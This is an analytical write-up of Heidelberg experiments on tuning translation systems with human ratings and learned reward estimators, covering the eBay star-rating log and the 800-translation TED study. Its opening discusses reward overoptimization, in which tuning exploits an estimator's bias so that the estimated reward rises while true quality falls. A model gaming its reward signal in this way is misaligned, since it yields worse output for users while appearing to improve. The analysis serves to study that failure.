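An invented example with two candidate translations shows how this can happen. The English title is "Bicycle Lock with 2 Keys". Candidate A is "Candado para bicicleta con 2 llaves", which is correct and deserves a rating of 0.9. Candidate B, "Bicycle Lock con 2 llaves", leaves the product itself in English and deserves 0.2. The estimator is nearly constant but slightly favours English words, so it predicts 0.53 for A and 0.56 for B. Before tuning, the system gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3:

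- estimated reward: 0.7 × 0.53 + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0.539
- true quality: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69

Training subtracts the average estimate, 0.539, from each reward. A then counts as −0.009 and becomes less probable, while B counts as +0.021 and becomes more probable. Suppose that tuning stops when A has a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8:

- estimated reward: 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 0.554
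- true quality: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34

The estimated reward has risen by 1.5 points out of 100, about as much as in the eBay experiment, and the true quality has halved. If the log contains only a third translation of the title, it can't prevent this, because neither A nor B has a rating of its own. The closeness of the two estimates doesn't help much either, because the researchers used the Adam optimiser, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients. A small difference can still change the model a lot if it is always in the same direction.

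The evidence for overoptimization comes from only two training runs on one set of ratings in one language pair. The researchers reported the estimated reward only at the end of tuning, so it is unknown whether the translations improved at first and then got worse. They also measured quality with BLEU and TER and did not ask shoppers to rate the new translations. Shoppers might in theory have given the tuned system more stars, since their stars had so little to do with quality. The estimator was also poor before any tuning, with a validation correlation of 0.12, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far one can safely tune against a good estimator.

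### Six BLEU points without the ratings

The best results from the star-rating log came from training on its translations without using the ratings. Kreutzer and colleagues treated the logged translations as references and trained the baseline system on them with maximum likelihood, which raised BLEU from 28.38 to 31.98. They then combined maximum likelihood with a reward for sampled translations, based on each sample's sentence-BLEU against the logged translation. This reached 34.47 BLEU and cut TER to 47.97. The same method with human references, which the researchers used in the simulation, reached 34.79 BLEU.

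Using the ratings to choose which translations to train on did not help either. Training only on the five-star titles gave 34.35 BLEU, while a random selection of the same size, in which 55% of the titles had five stars, gave 34.16. None of the differences between these combined systems was statistically significant. A reward from eBay's search logs gave a similar score of 34.52. This reward credited words from the Spanish query that had led a shopper to click on a title.

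The gain came from training on the production system's output, which passed on some of that system's ability to translate product titles. The production system was much better at them than the baseline, which had not been trained on any. For a title that begins "Unicorn Thread 12pcs Makeup Brushes Set", the baseline's entire translation was "galletas de maquillaje de 12pcs", or "12pcs makeup biscuits". The production system's translation was clumsy but included "Pinceles para Maquillaje", or "makeup brushes". A model trained on thousands of such examples learns the vocabulary and clipped style of product titles, even if many of the examples contain mistakes. Kreutzer and colleagues compare the effect to back-translation, a common technique in which developers train a system on machine-made sentence pairs.

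Direct learning gained nothing from the same translations, and its objective explains much of the difference. Suppose three translations in a batch have ratings of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 and equal probabilities. The average rating is 0.8, so the renormalised objective gives them weights of +0.2, +0.2 and −0.4, which add up to zero. Maximum likelihood gives each translation the same positive weight, which pulls the model towards the production system's style. Direct learning cancels that common pull and keeps only the differences between the ratings, which were noise in this log. It also gives the largest weight to the low rating, and annotators mostly rejected low ratings. The learning rate, which was a thousand times higher for maximum likelihood, may also have contributed.

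Given this result, a gain over the untuned baseline does not show that the ratings helped, because training on a better system's logged translations can improve a weaker system without any ratings. To test whether they did, an experiment has to compare the tuned system with one trained on the same translations with no ratings or with shuffled ones.

### Unreliable ratings or the wrong ratings

In their later paper on the 800 translations, Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the failure to unreliable ratings, because the same objectives had worked in simulation. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) also cites the eBay log as a case where noise may have prevented learning completely.

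The shuffled control supports this explanation for direct learning. The explanation is less certain for DC, because other things besides the ratings changed between the two settings. In the simulation, the logged translations came from the baseline, so the estimator trained on the kind of translation it later scored. With the stars, it trained on the production system's output and then scored samples from a much weaker system. The simulated DC run also used a learning rate a thousand times higher. Better ratings might have fixed the estimator's low correlation on the validation titles, but they still would not have covered empty titles or titles left in English.

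"Unreliable" could also mean either that the ratings were noisy or that they consistently measured something other than translation quality. Collecting more ratings per title would average out only the noise. The eBay stars had no detectable correlation with the annotators' judgements, so averaging might not have recovered any information about quality. The log could not show which was the case, because most titles had a single rating and the researchers could not tell the raters apart.

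## An estimator trained on ratings of 800 translations, mid-2018

After the eBay experiment, the Heidelberg group suspected that the shoppers' ratings had been too unreliable to learn from, so it collected its own under controlled conditions. Kreutzer and colleagues published the results in July 2018. Joshua Uyheng, an intern from Ateneo de Manila University, set up the rating forms and analysed how well the raters agreed. The group collected many ratings for each of very few translations, the reverse of eBay's approach. This reduced the noise but left the estimator with only 800 rated examples, compared with 62,470 in the eBay experiment, so the researchers had to keep it from memorising them.

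### Choosing the translations

The translations came from two German–English systems. One was the general system that the researchers later tuned. The other was the same system after further training on TED references, which had raised its BLEU on TED talks from 27.0 to 34.3. The researchers had both systems translate sentences from TED talks and discarded any sentence for which the outputs were identical.

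The researchers kept sentences whose references were 20 to 40 words long and scored the general and adapted systems' translations with chrF, a metric much like BLEU that counts overlapping sequences of characters instead of words. They then picked the 400 pairs with the largest difference in chrF and the smallest difference in length. Some pairs still differed in length. For a passage that begins "Ich habe einen Plan dafür" ("I have a plan for that"), the general system translated only the first of two sentences, while the adapted system translated both.

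An estimator can learn more from translations that differ widely in quality than from nearly equal ones. But the researchers needed reference translations both to select the pairs and to train the adapted system. A company without references for its own kind of text could not choose translations this way, though it could still collect ratings.

Half of the translations in the collection came from the system that the estimator would later score. This was also an advantage over the eBay log, whose translations all came from a system other than the one being tuned.

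The raters were university students who were fluent or native speakers of both languages. Sixteen rated single translations on a 5-point scale, and 14 compared the two translations in each pair and could answer that they had no preference. Both groups saw the German sentence but no reference translation, as users of a translation service would. The instructions were minimal and did not include eBay's definitions of each rating.

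To measure whether raters agreed with themselves, the researchers showed 200 of the 800 translations twice. The 5-point form therefore contained 1,000 items, divided into five parts so that no translation appeared twice in the same part. The pairwise form contained 500 items, including 100 repeated pairs.

### About 16,000 judgements

The estimator was trained on ratings of 800 translations, but the number of ratings is much larger. The published data, Heidelberg University's *HumanMT*, covers 1,000 items rated by 16 people, or about 16,000 judgements if everyone completed the form. The pairwise task adds as many as 7,000 more. On their conference poster, Kreutzer and colleagues report about 15 ratings for each translation. They are less careful in their 2020 review of learning from user feedback, where they describe the estimator as trained on "only a few hundred" user judgements.

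Rating requires less skill than correcting, but it saves little time when 16 people rate every sentence. If a student needs 15 seconds to read a German sentence and rate its translation, the 16,000 judgements would take 67 hours. Snover and colleagues measured 3 to 7 minutes per sentence for careful correction. At that rate, one person could correct all 800 translations in 40 to 93 hours, and every correction could serve as a reference.

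The repetition made the ratings much more reliable. Kreutzer and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between raters on the 5-point task was only 0.23. Values this low are common in translation. In *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-level Machine Translation Metrics*, Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2015) called low agreement one of the main obstacles to testing automatic scores on single sentences.

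Standardising each person's ratings, which corrects for harsh and generous raters, raised α to 0.28. The researchers then used the repeated translations to find the 8 most self-consistent of the 16 raters. Keeping only those 8 raised α to 0.51.

These values describe how well individual raters agree, but the estimator learns from averages over all of them. If α is treated as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula from test theory gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

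reliability of the average = k·α / (1 + (k − 1)·α)

| Ratings | α between raters | Calculated reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 raters, as given | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| 16 raters, standardised | 0.28 | 0.86 |
| 8 most consistent raters, standardised | 0.51 | 0.89 |

With only two ratings per translation, roughly the eBay average, standardised ratings from these students would reach only 0.44. Much of the improvement over eBay may therefore come from having more ratings per translation, regardless of any difference in the raters' care or skill. The calculation also suggests that discarding half of the raters should help the estimator very little, because the average over all 16 is almost as reliable as the average over the remaining half.

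The formula assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If most of them overlook a mistranslation because the English reads well, the average will be stable but wrong. Kreutzer similarly notes in her thesis that even reliable ratings may be inaccurate and mislead the system.

### Turning ratings into labels

The estimator needs one number between 0 and 1 for each translation. The researchers standardised the ratings by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. The formula in Kreutzer's thesis includes only the subtraction, but the thesis and the paper both refer to Z-scores, which also require the division. The researchers then averaged the standardised ratings across raters and rescaled the averages linearly to between 0 and 1.

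Two invented raters show what this changes. Rater 1 is generous and gives almost everything a 4, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Rater 2 is harsher and uses more of the scale, with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1.0. In this example, the averages for the whole collection range from −2.25 to +1.75, so the last step adds 2.25 and divides by 4.

| | Translation A | Translation B |
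|---|---|---|
| Rater 1's rating | 4 | 3 |
| Rater 2's rating | 3 | 4 |
| Average of the ratings | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Rater 1, standardised | 0 | −2.0 |
| Rater 2, standardised | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Average, standardised | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| Label | 0.63 | 0.50 |

The raw averages are equal, but A gets the higher label. Rater 1 rarely goes below 4, so a 3 from that rater is strong criticism. A 4 from rater 2 is praise, but it is less unusual.

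This correction works only if one knows who gave each rating, which the eBay researchers did not. It also helps that all 16 students rated the same translations. If some students had been given worse translations, their lower means would have reflected a real difference in quality, which standardising would have removed. In *ReMedy*, Tan and Monz (2025) cite later work in which standardising improved predictions for single translations but could make comparisons between whole translation systems worse.

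Averaging the ratings discards information about how much the raters disagreed. One translation in the collection begins "It must be for me here and now" and ends with the ungrammatical "that my concern is". Its mean standardised rating was −0.70, and the raters largely agreed, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Another reads "Find out how you would survive", which translates the first of two German sentences correctly but omits the second. It averaged −0.79, with a standard deviation of 1.31, because some raters minded the omission much more than others. The estimator is therefore trained on almost the same label for both translations, with no indication of how certain either label is.

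### Two loss functions

For the 5-point ratings, the researchers trained the estimator to minimise the mean squared error between the label r and the prediction r̂ over n rated translations:

L = (1/n) Σ_i (r(y_i) − r̂(y_i))²

The pairwise task provides no label for a single translation, only the share of raters who preferred each of the two. The researchers therefore used the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability of preference:

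P̂(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r̂(y₁) / (exp r̂(y₁) + exp r̂(y₂))

The loss for the pair is −(Q₁ log P̂₁ + Q₂ log P̂₂), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the shares of raters who preferred y₁ and y₂, and P̂₁ and P̂₂ are the matching predictions. Suppose 9 of the 14 raters prefer the first translation, 3 prefer the second and 2 have no preference. The loss is lowest when P̂₁ is 9/12 = 0.75, which requires the first score to exceed the second by log 3, or 1.10. The two undecided raters do not affect this target. In the thesis's version of the formula, they only reduce the pair's weight, although their answers are evidence that the translations are about equally good.

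The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 2.1 and 1.0 give the same loss as scores of 0.1 and −1.0. A pair of good translations and a pair of bad ones can therefore produce the same training signal, whereas their 5-point ratings would differ.

### The network

Researchers in quality estimation (QE) had already built models that predict a translation's quality without a reference translation. Kreutzer and colleagues considered the best of these models unsuitable because they relied on hand-designed linguistic features, combinations of several models, or word-level labels. QE models also usually had more training data, with labels derived from corrected translations. Kreutzer's team instead extended the convolutional network from the eBay experiment.

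The network first splits both sentences into subwords, which are frequent words or pieces of words, and pads each sentence to 100 positions. It represents each subword as a vector of 500 numbers. The researchers learned these vectors beforehand from the general German–English text with word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words used in similar contexts. They kept the vectors fixed while training the estimator.

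Keeping the subword vectors fixed is a precaution against overfitting. A vocabulary of roughly 30,000 subwords with 500 numbers each has 15 million numbers, while the 800 rated translations contain perhaps 24,000 English words. If training could change the vectors, the network could store quirks of individual rated sentences in them. Most subwords would never appear in those sentences, so their vectors would stay the same while those of related words changed.

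Ten more numbers per subword indicate whether it is a fragment of a longer word. The general system sometimes combined fragments into words that do not exist, such as "eukarypes" for "eukaryotes". These numbers make such errors easier to detect.

The German and English vectors then pass through separate bidirectional LSTMs. An LSTM is a network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary. A bidirectional LSTM processes the sequence in both directions, so its output at each position reflects the words before and after. The eBay network had no LSTM layer, and its filters worked directly on the word vectors.

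The network joins the German and English outputs position by position and applies filters to windows of 2 to 15 positions. The wide windows are useful because a German verb at the end of a clause may be several positions away from its English equivalent. It has 50 filters for each width, 700 in total, half as many as in the eBay network. As in that network, a final layer combines the highest value from each filter into one predicted reward.

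Before this last step, the researchers applied dropout, which sets a random half of the 700 values to zero at each training step. A filter might respond only to the word "Beethoven", which happens to appear in two highly rated translations. With dropout, the network can't rely on that filter, because its value is set to zero half of the time.

### 90,000 translations scored against references

Fixed vectors and dropout limit what the network can memorise, but they add no training examples. To keep the estimator from overfitting, the researchers relied mainly on a second, much larger training set, which they made from text that already had reference translations.

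The researchers took 10,000 random German sentences from the general parallel text and had the general system translate them. They kept translations from nine ranks of the beam search for each sentence, 90,000 in total, and scored each one with sentence-BLEU against the reference. During training, each batch came from this auxiliary set with probability 0.8 and from the human-rated set with probability 0.2, which worked best of the mixtures they tried.

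On average, four out of five training steps used no human ratings. But for every 90,000 draws from the auxiliary set, there were about 22,500 from the 800 rated translations, so the network trained on each rated translation about 28 times as often as on each auxiliary one.

The auxiliary batches restrain overfitting because the network uses the same parameters for both sets. If it memorised that translations mentioning Beethoven have high ratings, it would also give high scores to poor auxiliary translations that mention him, and the next batches would correct this. The nine candidates per sentence also help because they often differ in only a few words, and an estimator has to judge such small differences when it scores several samples for one sentence during tuning.

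According to Kreutzer's thesis, the auxiliary set was also meant to keep the estimator in line with BLEU. The eBay estimator had behaved very differently from BLEU, and the researchers again planned to judge the tuned system mainly by BLEU. This makes sense as engineering, but it complicates any claim about learning from human ratings, because the auxiliary scores come from references and train the estimator to predict a measure closely related to BLEU. Some of the estimator's usefulness could therefore have nothing to do with the students' ratings.

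These references already existed in the general parallel text, so the method is still practical where references are missing only for the new domain. But the researchers also used TED references to develop the estimator. They tuned its settings on another 1,200 TED translations, presumably by the same comparison with TER as in the final test.

Combining the two sets also mixes two scales that both run from 0 to 1 but mean different things. A sentence-BLEU score of 0.3 can belong to a good translation that is worded differently from the reference, while a human label of 0.3 means that raters placed the translation towards the bottom of the collection. The network has only one output for both, so the auxiliary scores may pull its predictions away from the human scale. The network could partly avoid this by learning to tell TED talks from general text, but that would weaken the protection against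 overfitting.

### How well the estimators predicted TER

Kreutzer and colleagues tested the estimators on 1,314 TED translations outside the training set. They had no human ratings for these, so they compared the predicted rewards with TER. Because a high TER means a bad translation, a good estimator should have a negative correlation with it, and −1 would mean that the estimator ranked the translations in exactly the order of their TER, from best to worst. For comparison, the researchers also trained estimators on the same translations with simulated labels computed from sentence-BLEU. These were the rank correlations (Spearman's ρ):

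| Labels for the small training set | Squared-error loss | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, from sentence-BLEU | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Human | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Human, filtered for reliability | −0.23 | −0.13 |

All of these correlations are weak. If predictions and TER are both roughly normally distributed, a ρ of −0.22 means the estimator would pick the translation with the lower TER in about 57 of 100 random pairs, compared with 50 by chance. For the estimators trained on preferences, the figure is about 54.

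A weak estimator can still be useful because tuning averages its scores over a very large number of sampled translations. The tuned system did gain about one BLEU point. The test mostly compares translations of different sentences, some of which are harder to translate than others, whereas tuning requires ranking several translations of the same sentence. The estimator could be better or worse at that than a ρ of −0.22 suggests.

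Filtering the raters nearly doubled their agreement but barely changed the result. This fits the calculation above, in which filtering raised the reliability of the averaged labels only from 0.86 to 0.89. With 1,314 test translations, chance can move each correlation up or down by about 0.05, and the researchers reported only one figure for each estimator. The difference between −0.22 and −0.23 is therefore too small to support any conclusion.

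Noise in the ratings can't be the main reason for the weak correlations either. The estimator trained on simulated labels, which contained no human disagreement, still reached a correlation of only −0.26 with TER. It also had an advantage in this test, because its labels were sentence-BLEU scores, and sentence-BLEU and TER both compare a translation with a reference.

The small gap between human and simulated labels could mean that the human ratings worked well, or that both estimators learned mostly from the auxiliary set. The two estimators shared that set of 90,000 and differed only in the labels of the 800 translations. The researchers did not report results for an estimator trained on the auxiliary set alone, or for one trained with the ratings shuffled, like the control in the eBay experiment. Either would have shown how much the students' ratings added, which the correlation of −0.22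 does not show by itself.

### Why preferences did worse

Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that 5-point ratings are more useful than pairwise preferences for estimating translation quality. Later papers from Heidelberg repeat this and often add that the 5-point ratings were more reliable. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, cite the 2018 paper as a reason to look for alternatives to pairwise judgements. The evidence for higher reliability is limited, though. Before standardising and filtering, agreement between raters (α) was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for preferences, which Kreutzer and colleagues described as comparable. Agreement was higher for ratings, at 0.51 against 0.39, only after filtering, which kept 8 of the 16 raters in one task and 5 of the 14 in the other. Raters in the pairwise task agreed with themselves more often, but the difference was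 not significant.

The gap in the estimators' correlations is larger, but factors other than the type of judgement could have caused it. There were 400 labelled pairs compared with 800 labelled translations, and each pair had to inform the scores of two translations. The Bradley–Terry loss also compares only translations of the same sentence, whereas the TER test mostly compares translations of different sentences.

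The simulated preferences were a further handicap. The researchers calculated them by treating sentence-BLEU scores as Bradley–Terry scores. A translation with a sentence-BLEU of 0.5 should clearly beat one with 0.3, but the formula gives it a preference of only 55%. Even a perfect translation gets only 73% against a worthless one. A network that predicts 50% for every pair already comes close to most of these targets. Kreutzer and colleagues say that such targets are less expressive than the preferences of several raters, and use this to explain why clean simulated labels gave no advantage in the pairwise case. If the auxiliary pairs used the same formula, as seems likely, most of the training steps for the human pairwise estimator also used targets near 50%.

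Later work suggests that the loss itself was not the problem. Tan and Monz trained a model on large public collections of translation ratings and found that a Bradley–Terry loss worked better than regression with the same underlying network. They derived their pairs from absolute ratings of individual translations, so the result supports using the loss but does not show that people should be asked for preferences.

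### Overfitting and the limits of the test

Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that the correlations were low because the estimators, particularly the pairwise ones, overfitted the small training set. This is plausible despite the auxiliary data, because the network saw each human label so many times. Confirming it would require comparing the estimators' errors on their training translations with their errors on new ones, but the paper reports only the correlations on new ones. An estimator that did poorly on both would be too weak or badly trained, and further limiting how much it can memorize would not help.

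Using TER also limits the correlation, independently of overfitting. Each test translation was compared with one human reference, so a correct translation that is worded differently needs many edits. Even an estimator that predicted human ratings perfectly would therefore fall well short of a correlation of −1 on this test. Research on QE normally avoids this problem by counting the edits a person made to correct that particular translation.

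How far short the estimator falls is unknown. The researchers could have estimated this by correlating the students' ratings of the 800 translations with TER, but they did not report that comparison. The estimator's −0.22 would be respectable if the ratings themselves had reached only −0.4, but poor if they had reached −0.8.

Some evidence suggests that the ratings and the automatic scores disagreed. The adapted system scored more than 7 BLEU points higher than the general one on TED talks, but a later analysis in Kreutzer's thesis found that the raters preferred its translations only slightly. The selection of pairs may partly explain this, since a large difference in chrF could favour either system.

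A direct test would have held back some of the rated translations and checked whether the estimator could predict their ratings. This would have left fewer than 800 for training, but rotating the held-back group, as in cross-validation, would have used them all. The published test measures how well an estimator trained partly on human ratings predicts overlap with references, so how well it predicted the raters' judgements remains unmeasured.

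## Tuning a translation system against the 800-translation estimator

The weak correlations with TER did not show whether the estimators were good enough to learn from. In the second half of the experiment, Kreutzer and colleagues used each estimator to supply rewards for the general German–English model and measured how much its translations of TED talks improved. With the estimator trained on the students' 5-point ratings, BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1. It is hard to tell how much of that gain came from the ratings, because the estimator also learned from other data that the researchers did not test separately.

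### From estimated rewards to updates

The starting model had been trained on 5.9 million general sentence pairs. During tuning, it received German sentences from TED talks, presumably from the TED training set, and sampled five English translations of each. The estimator scored all five, and REINFORCE used the scores to update the model, so this step needed no reference translations.

As in the eBay experiment, the researchers subtracted a running average from the rewards. That average covers all sentences, so the estimator may score all five translations of an easy sentence above it. The effect of scoring all five high cancels out on average, so the tuning depends on how the estimator ranks them against each other.

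The paper's formula approximates the expected reward by summing p·r over the five samples, where p is a sample's probability and r its reward. The gradient of p·r is p·r·∇log p, so each sample is weighted by its probability as well as its reward. Random sampling already draws probable translations more often, so if the researchers' code followed the formula literally, the method favoured probable translations twice.

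Each update covered 20 source sentences and their 100 sampled translations, because larger batches did not fit into memory. One pass over 153,000 sentences would take 7,650 updates. The learning rate was a tenth of the rate in the original training, which kept each step small.

### A temperature of 0.5

The estimator was trained mostly on translations from beam search, which looks for probable translations. Random sampling also produces improbable ones, with odd words or broken sentences. The training data contained few of these, so the estimator's scores for them could be badly wrong. To keep the samples close to the training data, the researchers lowered the sampling temperature, which makes improbable words less likely to be chosen.

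At each position, the translation model computes a raw score o for every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the temperature τ divides each score beforehand:

p_i = exp(o_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(o_j/τ)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Kreutzer and colleagues used 0.5, which doubles every raw score. Doubling a score squares its exponential, so the new probabilities are the squares of the old ones, rescaled to add up to one. For three candidate words, the calculation is:

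| Word | Original probability | Squared | Probability at τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.49/0.54 = 0.91 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04/0.54 = 0.07 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01/0.54 = 0.02 |

The effect grows with the length of the sentence. If every position in a 20-word translation had these three probabilities, ordinary sampling would pick a less probable word about six times per translation. At a temperature of 0.5, it would do so about twice. The chance of picking the most probable word at all 20 positions would rise from less than 0.1% to 14%.

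At a lower temperature, the system finds improvements more slowly, because tuning can only reinforce translations that the model draws. If word C is the right choice for a TED talk, the model now draws it once in 54 times instead of once in 10. It may never draw improvements that require several unlikely words in a row.

The temperature limits overoptimization only while bad translations are improbable. Suppose the estimator overrates a wrong word that has a probability of 0.3 under the model, while the correct word has 0.7. At a temperature of 0.5, the model draws the wrong word only 16% of the time, so tuning reinforces it less than it would at a temperature of 1. But if tuning still raises the wrong word's probability to 0.7, the model will draw it 84% of the time. The temperature makes the current model's most probable words even more probable, including those it learned from the estimator's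 mistakes. Unlike the KL penalty later used in RLHF, it does not penalize the model for moving away from its starting point.

In the *Supplementary Material for “Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback”*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler call the learning rate and the temperature the most critical settings. They do not report results at other temperatures, so the effect of their choice of temperature is unknown.

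### The results

The researchers tested the tuned systems on 6,750 TED sentences with references. For comparison, they tuned other systems with simulated labels, which replaced the students' judgements of the same 800 translations with scores based on sentence-BLEU. They also tried direct learning from the logged ratings, without an estimator. In one further simulation, the system received a true automatic score, computed from the TED references, for every translation it drew. These were the BLEU scores, with standard deviations over three runs for the systems that learned from samples:

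| Training after the general model | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Direct learning from 800 logged ratings | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Estimator trained on pairwise preferences | 27.8 ± 0.09 | 27.8 ± 0.01 |
| Estimator trained on 5-point ratings or sentence-BLEU | 28.1 ± 0.01 | 28.2 ± 0.09 |
| True score for every sample, no estimator | – | 32.5 ± 0.01 |
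| Ordinary training on TED references | 34.3 | – |

All the tuned systems were significantly better than the baseline, and two other reference-based metrics, METEOR and BEER, showed the same pattern. The gain of 1.1 points is 15% of the gain from training on the TED references, which Kreutzer and colleagues treat as the upper bound for adapting the model with human rewards.

Training the estimator on ratings from only the eight most consistent raters made no difference to the translation system's BLEU score, which was again 28.1, though the spread between runs was larger, at 0.20. On their conference poster, Kreutzer and colleagues nonetheless credit normalised and filtered 5-point ratings with the best translation gains. The filtered system was ahead only on METEOR, by 31.6 to 31.5, and on BEER, by 60.29 to 60.21. These leads are too small to show that filtering helped.

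The estimators trained on preferences gained 0.8 points with either kind of label. Histograms of their predictions in Kreutzer's thesis show that they were poor at distinguishing small differences in quality, which may explain the size of the gain. Tuning depends on such differences, because five samples drawn at a low temperature often differ in only a few words. The preference estimators also had half as many labelled examples, so the comparison is not a clean test of how people should give feedback.

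Direct learning gained half a point, and Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the small gain to overfitting. The log held only 800 translations, or 14 batches, and the system could not try any others. The ratings may have contributed little even to this gain. Half of the logged translations came from the system already trained on TED references, as marked in Heidelberg University's published data. Imitating them could improve the general model, much as imitating the production system's titles did at eBay. Human and simulated labels led to identical scores, which fits this explanation.

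The paper and Kreutzer's thesis also differ on how strongly direct learning imitates the logged translations. According to the paper, the researchers renormalised probabilities within each batch, which makes translations with below-average ratings less probable. Kreutzer writes that translations with low ratings are reinforced too, but with a smaller reward. That is true of the objective without renormalisation, which comes close to plain imitation when most ratings are similar.

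### What limited the gain

The system with a true score for every sample finished 4.4 points ahead of the one with the human-trained estimator. Training the estimator on clean simulated labels instead of the students' ratings accounted for 0.1 points of this gap, and replacing the estimator with the true score accounted for the other 4.3. In this experiment, the estimator's poor generalisation to new translations hurt performance far more than the noise in the ratings did.

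The eBay simulation supports the same conclusion. Kreutzer and colleagues trained an estimator on 60,000 clean labels, and tuning with it achieved 80% of the gain from using true scores for every sample. For TED talks, tuning with an estimator trained on 800 clean labels and the auxiliary data achieved 22%. The language pair, the type of text and the tuning objective also differed, so the number of labels cannot account for the whole difference. But clean labels alone evidently did not guarantee a useful estimator.

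Some of the 4.3 points may come from a better reward formula rather than from generalisation, because the automatic score changed along with the estimator. The researchers computed the true scores with GLEU and the simulated labels with smoothed sentence-BLEU. A Google team proposed GLEU in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) because it avoids BLEU's drawbacks as a reward for single sentences, while agreeing well with BLEU over a whole test set. The change of formula is unlikely to explain most of the 4.3 points, since true sentence-BLEU scores had added 3.4 points in the eBay simulation.

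A more serious difficulty is that the true score depends on each sentence's reference translation, which no estimator has. Suppose a German sentence could be translated equally well with "begin" or "start", and the TED translator chose "start". GLEU rewards "start" and steers the system towards this translator's habits, which also raises BLEU on the test set. An estimator that predicted human judgements perfectly would score both translations equally. Tuning with it would probably raise BLEU less than tuning with the true score, even with no generalisation error, so 32.5 is too high a target for a model that works without references.

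Both estimators learned mostly from the same auxiliary data, so the 0.1-point result shows only that cleaner ratings would hardly have helped this estimator. Noise in the ratings might have mattered if there had been more of them or if the estimator had relied on them more heavily.

The standard deviations do not settle this either, because they measure variation across three tuning runs with different random seeds, and Kreutzer and colleagues do not mention retraining the estimators. Two estimators trained on the same labels from different random starting points might have led to BLEU scores more than 0.1 apart.

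### References used to choose the settings

The experiment was meant to represent a domain where people can supply ratings but no references. However, the researchers used a development set of 6,969 TED sentences with references to choose the temperature, the learning rate and when to stop tuning. This does not invalidate the measured gain, because the test sentences were separate, but it makes the gain harder to reproduce where there are no references.

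The stopping point matters most for overoptimization. BLEU could rise during tuning, peak and then fall as the system exploits the estimator's mistakes. Using references to stop early saves the system near its peak and hides the decline. Kreutzer and colleagues don't report how BLEU changed during tuning or the estimated reward of the final systems, so the experiment cannot show whether further tuning would have led to overoptimization. A company without references could not rely on the estimated reward to decide when to stop, so it would have to guess or ask people to rate translations from several stages of tuning.

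A team that had 6,969 translated sentences from the right domain could also train on them directly. They cover 17 times as many source sentences as the 400 in the rating study. The researchers did not report how much this training would gain, which would have been useful to compare with the 1.1 points.

### Controls that would isolate the ratings

The estimator-tuned system drew on the students' ratings, the 90,000 auxiliary translations with sentence-BLEU scores, and the German TED sentences used for tuning. Only the ratings were new human feedback. An estimator trained on the auxiliary data alone would have shown what the system could gain without the ratings. No such estimator appears in the paper, its supplement, or chapter 5 of Kreutzer's thesis, which repeats the experiment's results and extends the analysis of the ratings.

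The published scores do not show how much of the gain came from the human ratings. If tuning against an estimator trained only on the auxiliary data had also reached 28.1 BLEU, the ratings would have contributed nothing, whereas a score of 27.0 would mean the whole gain depended on them. Such an estimator might even have led to a score above 28.1, since mixing human ratings with sentence-BLEU on one scale may have made the estimator less accurate. The published scores vary by 0.3 to 0.4 points with the type of loss and hardly at all with the source of the labels. That pattern could arise if the human ratings were effective, but also if most of the gain came from the auxiliary data.

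Another easy test would have been to shuffle the students' ratings among the 800 translations, as the eBay control did with star ratings. The paper reports no such control for either direct learning or the estimators.

Gains were also easier to obtain because the baseline, a general model, had not been tuned on TED talks. According to *RL in NMT*, a Heidelberg University blog post on reinforcement learning in translation, researchers have reported large gains when the baseline had not been tuned on the kind of text used in the test. A fairer comparison would have let the general model adapt to TED talks without ratings, for instance by training on its own beam-search translations of the German sentences. In her thesis, Kreutzer concludes from the eBay results that researchers should treat such self-training as a strong baseline.

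Self-training would also have addressed the worry that the method only reinforces what the model already prefers. A low temperature encourages such reinforcement. Critics later suspected that whether such tuning succeeds depends more on the shape of the model's output distribution than on the reward. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) reported evidence against this from other experiments.

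The 1.1-point gain therefore came from the complete procedure, including the small set of ratings, the large set of scored translations and the reference-based settings. Using an estimator gained 0.6 points more than direct learning from the same human labels, which supports the use of an estimator. But the estimator also brought in the auxiliary data and let the system train on many more TED sentences, so the extra gain cannot be attributed to better use of the 800 ratings alone.

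### Reliable ratings as an explanation

Kreutzer and colleagues also conclude that more reliable ratings produce better estimators, which in turn produce better translation systems. Their comparisons offer little support for the link from better estimators to better systems. Filtering the raters nearly doubled their agreement but left BLEU unchanged, and perfectly consistent simulated labels raised it by only 0.1 points.

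The argument then rests mainly on the contrast with the eBay experiment, where unreliable ratings had led to no gain. But the two experiments differed in more than reliability. The TED estimator had auxiliary data that kept it in line with BLEU, half of its rated translations came from the model it would later score, and the tuning objective was different. Any of these differences could have helped an estimator that would otherwise have failed. Kreutzer is more cautious in her thesis and calls the general relation between reliability and translation gains an open question.

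### No human judgement of the tuned system

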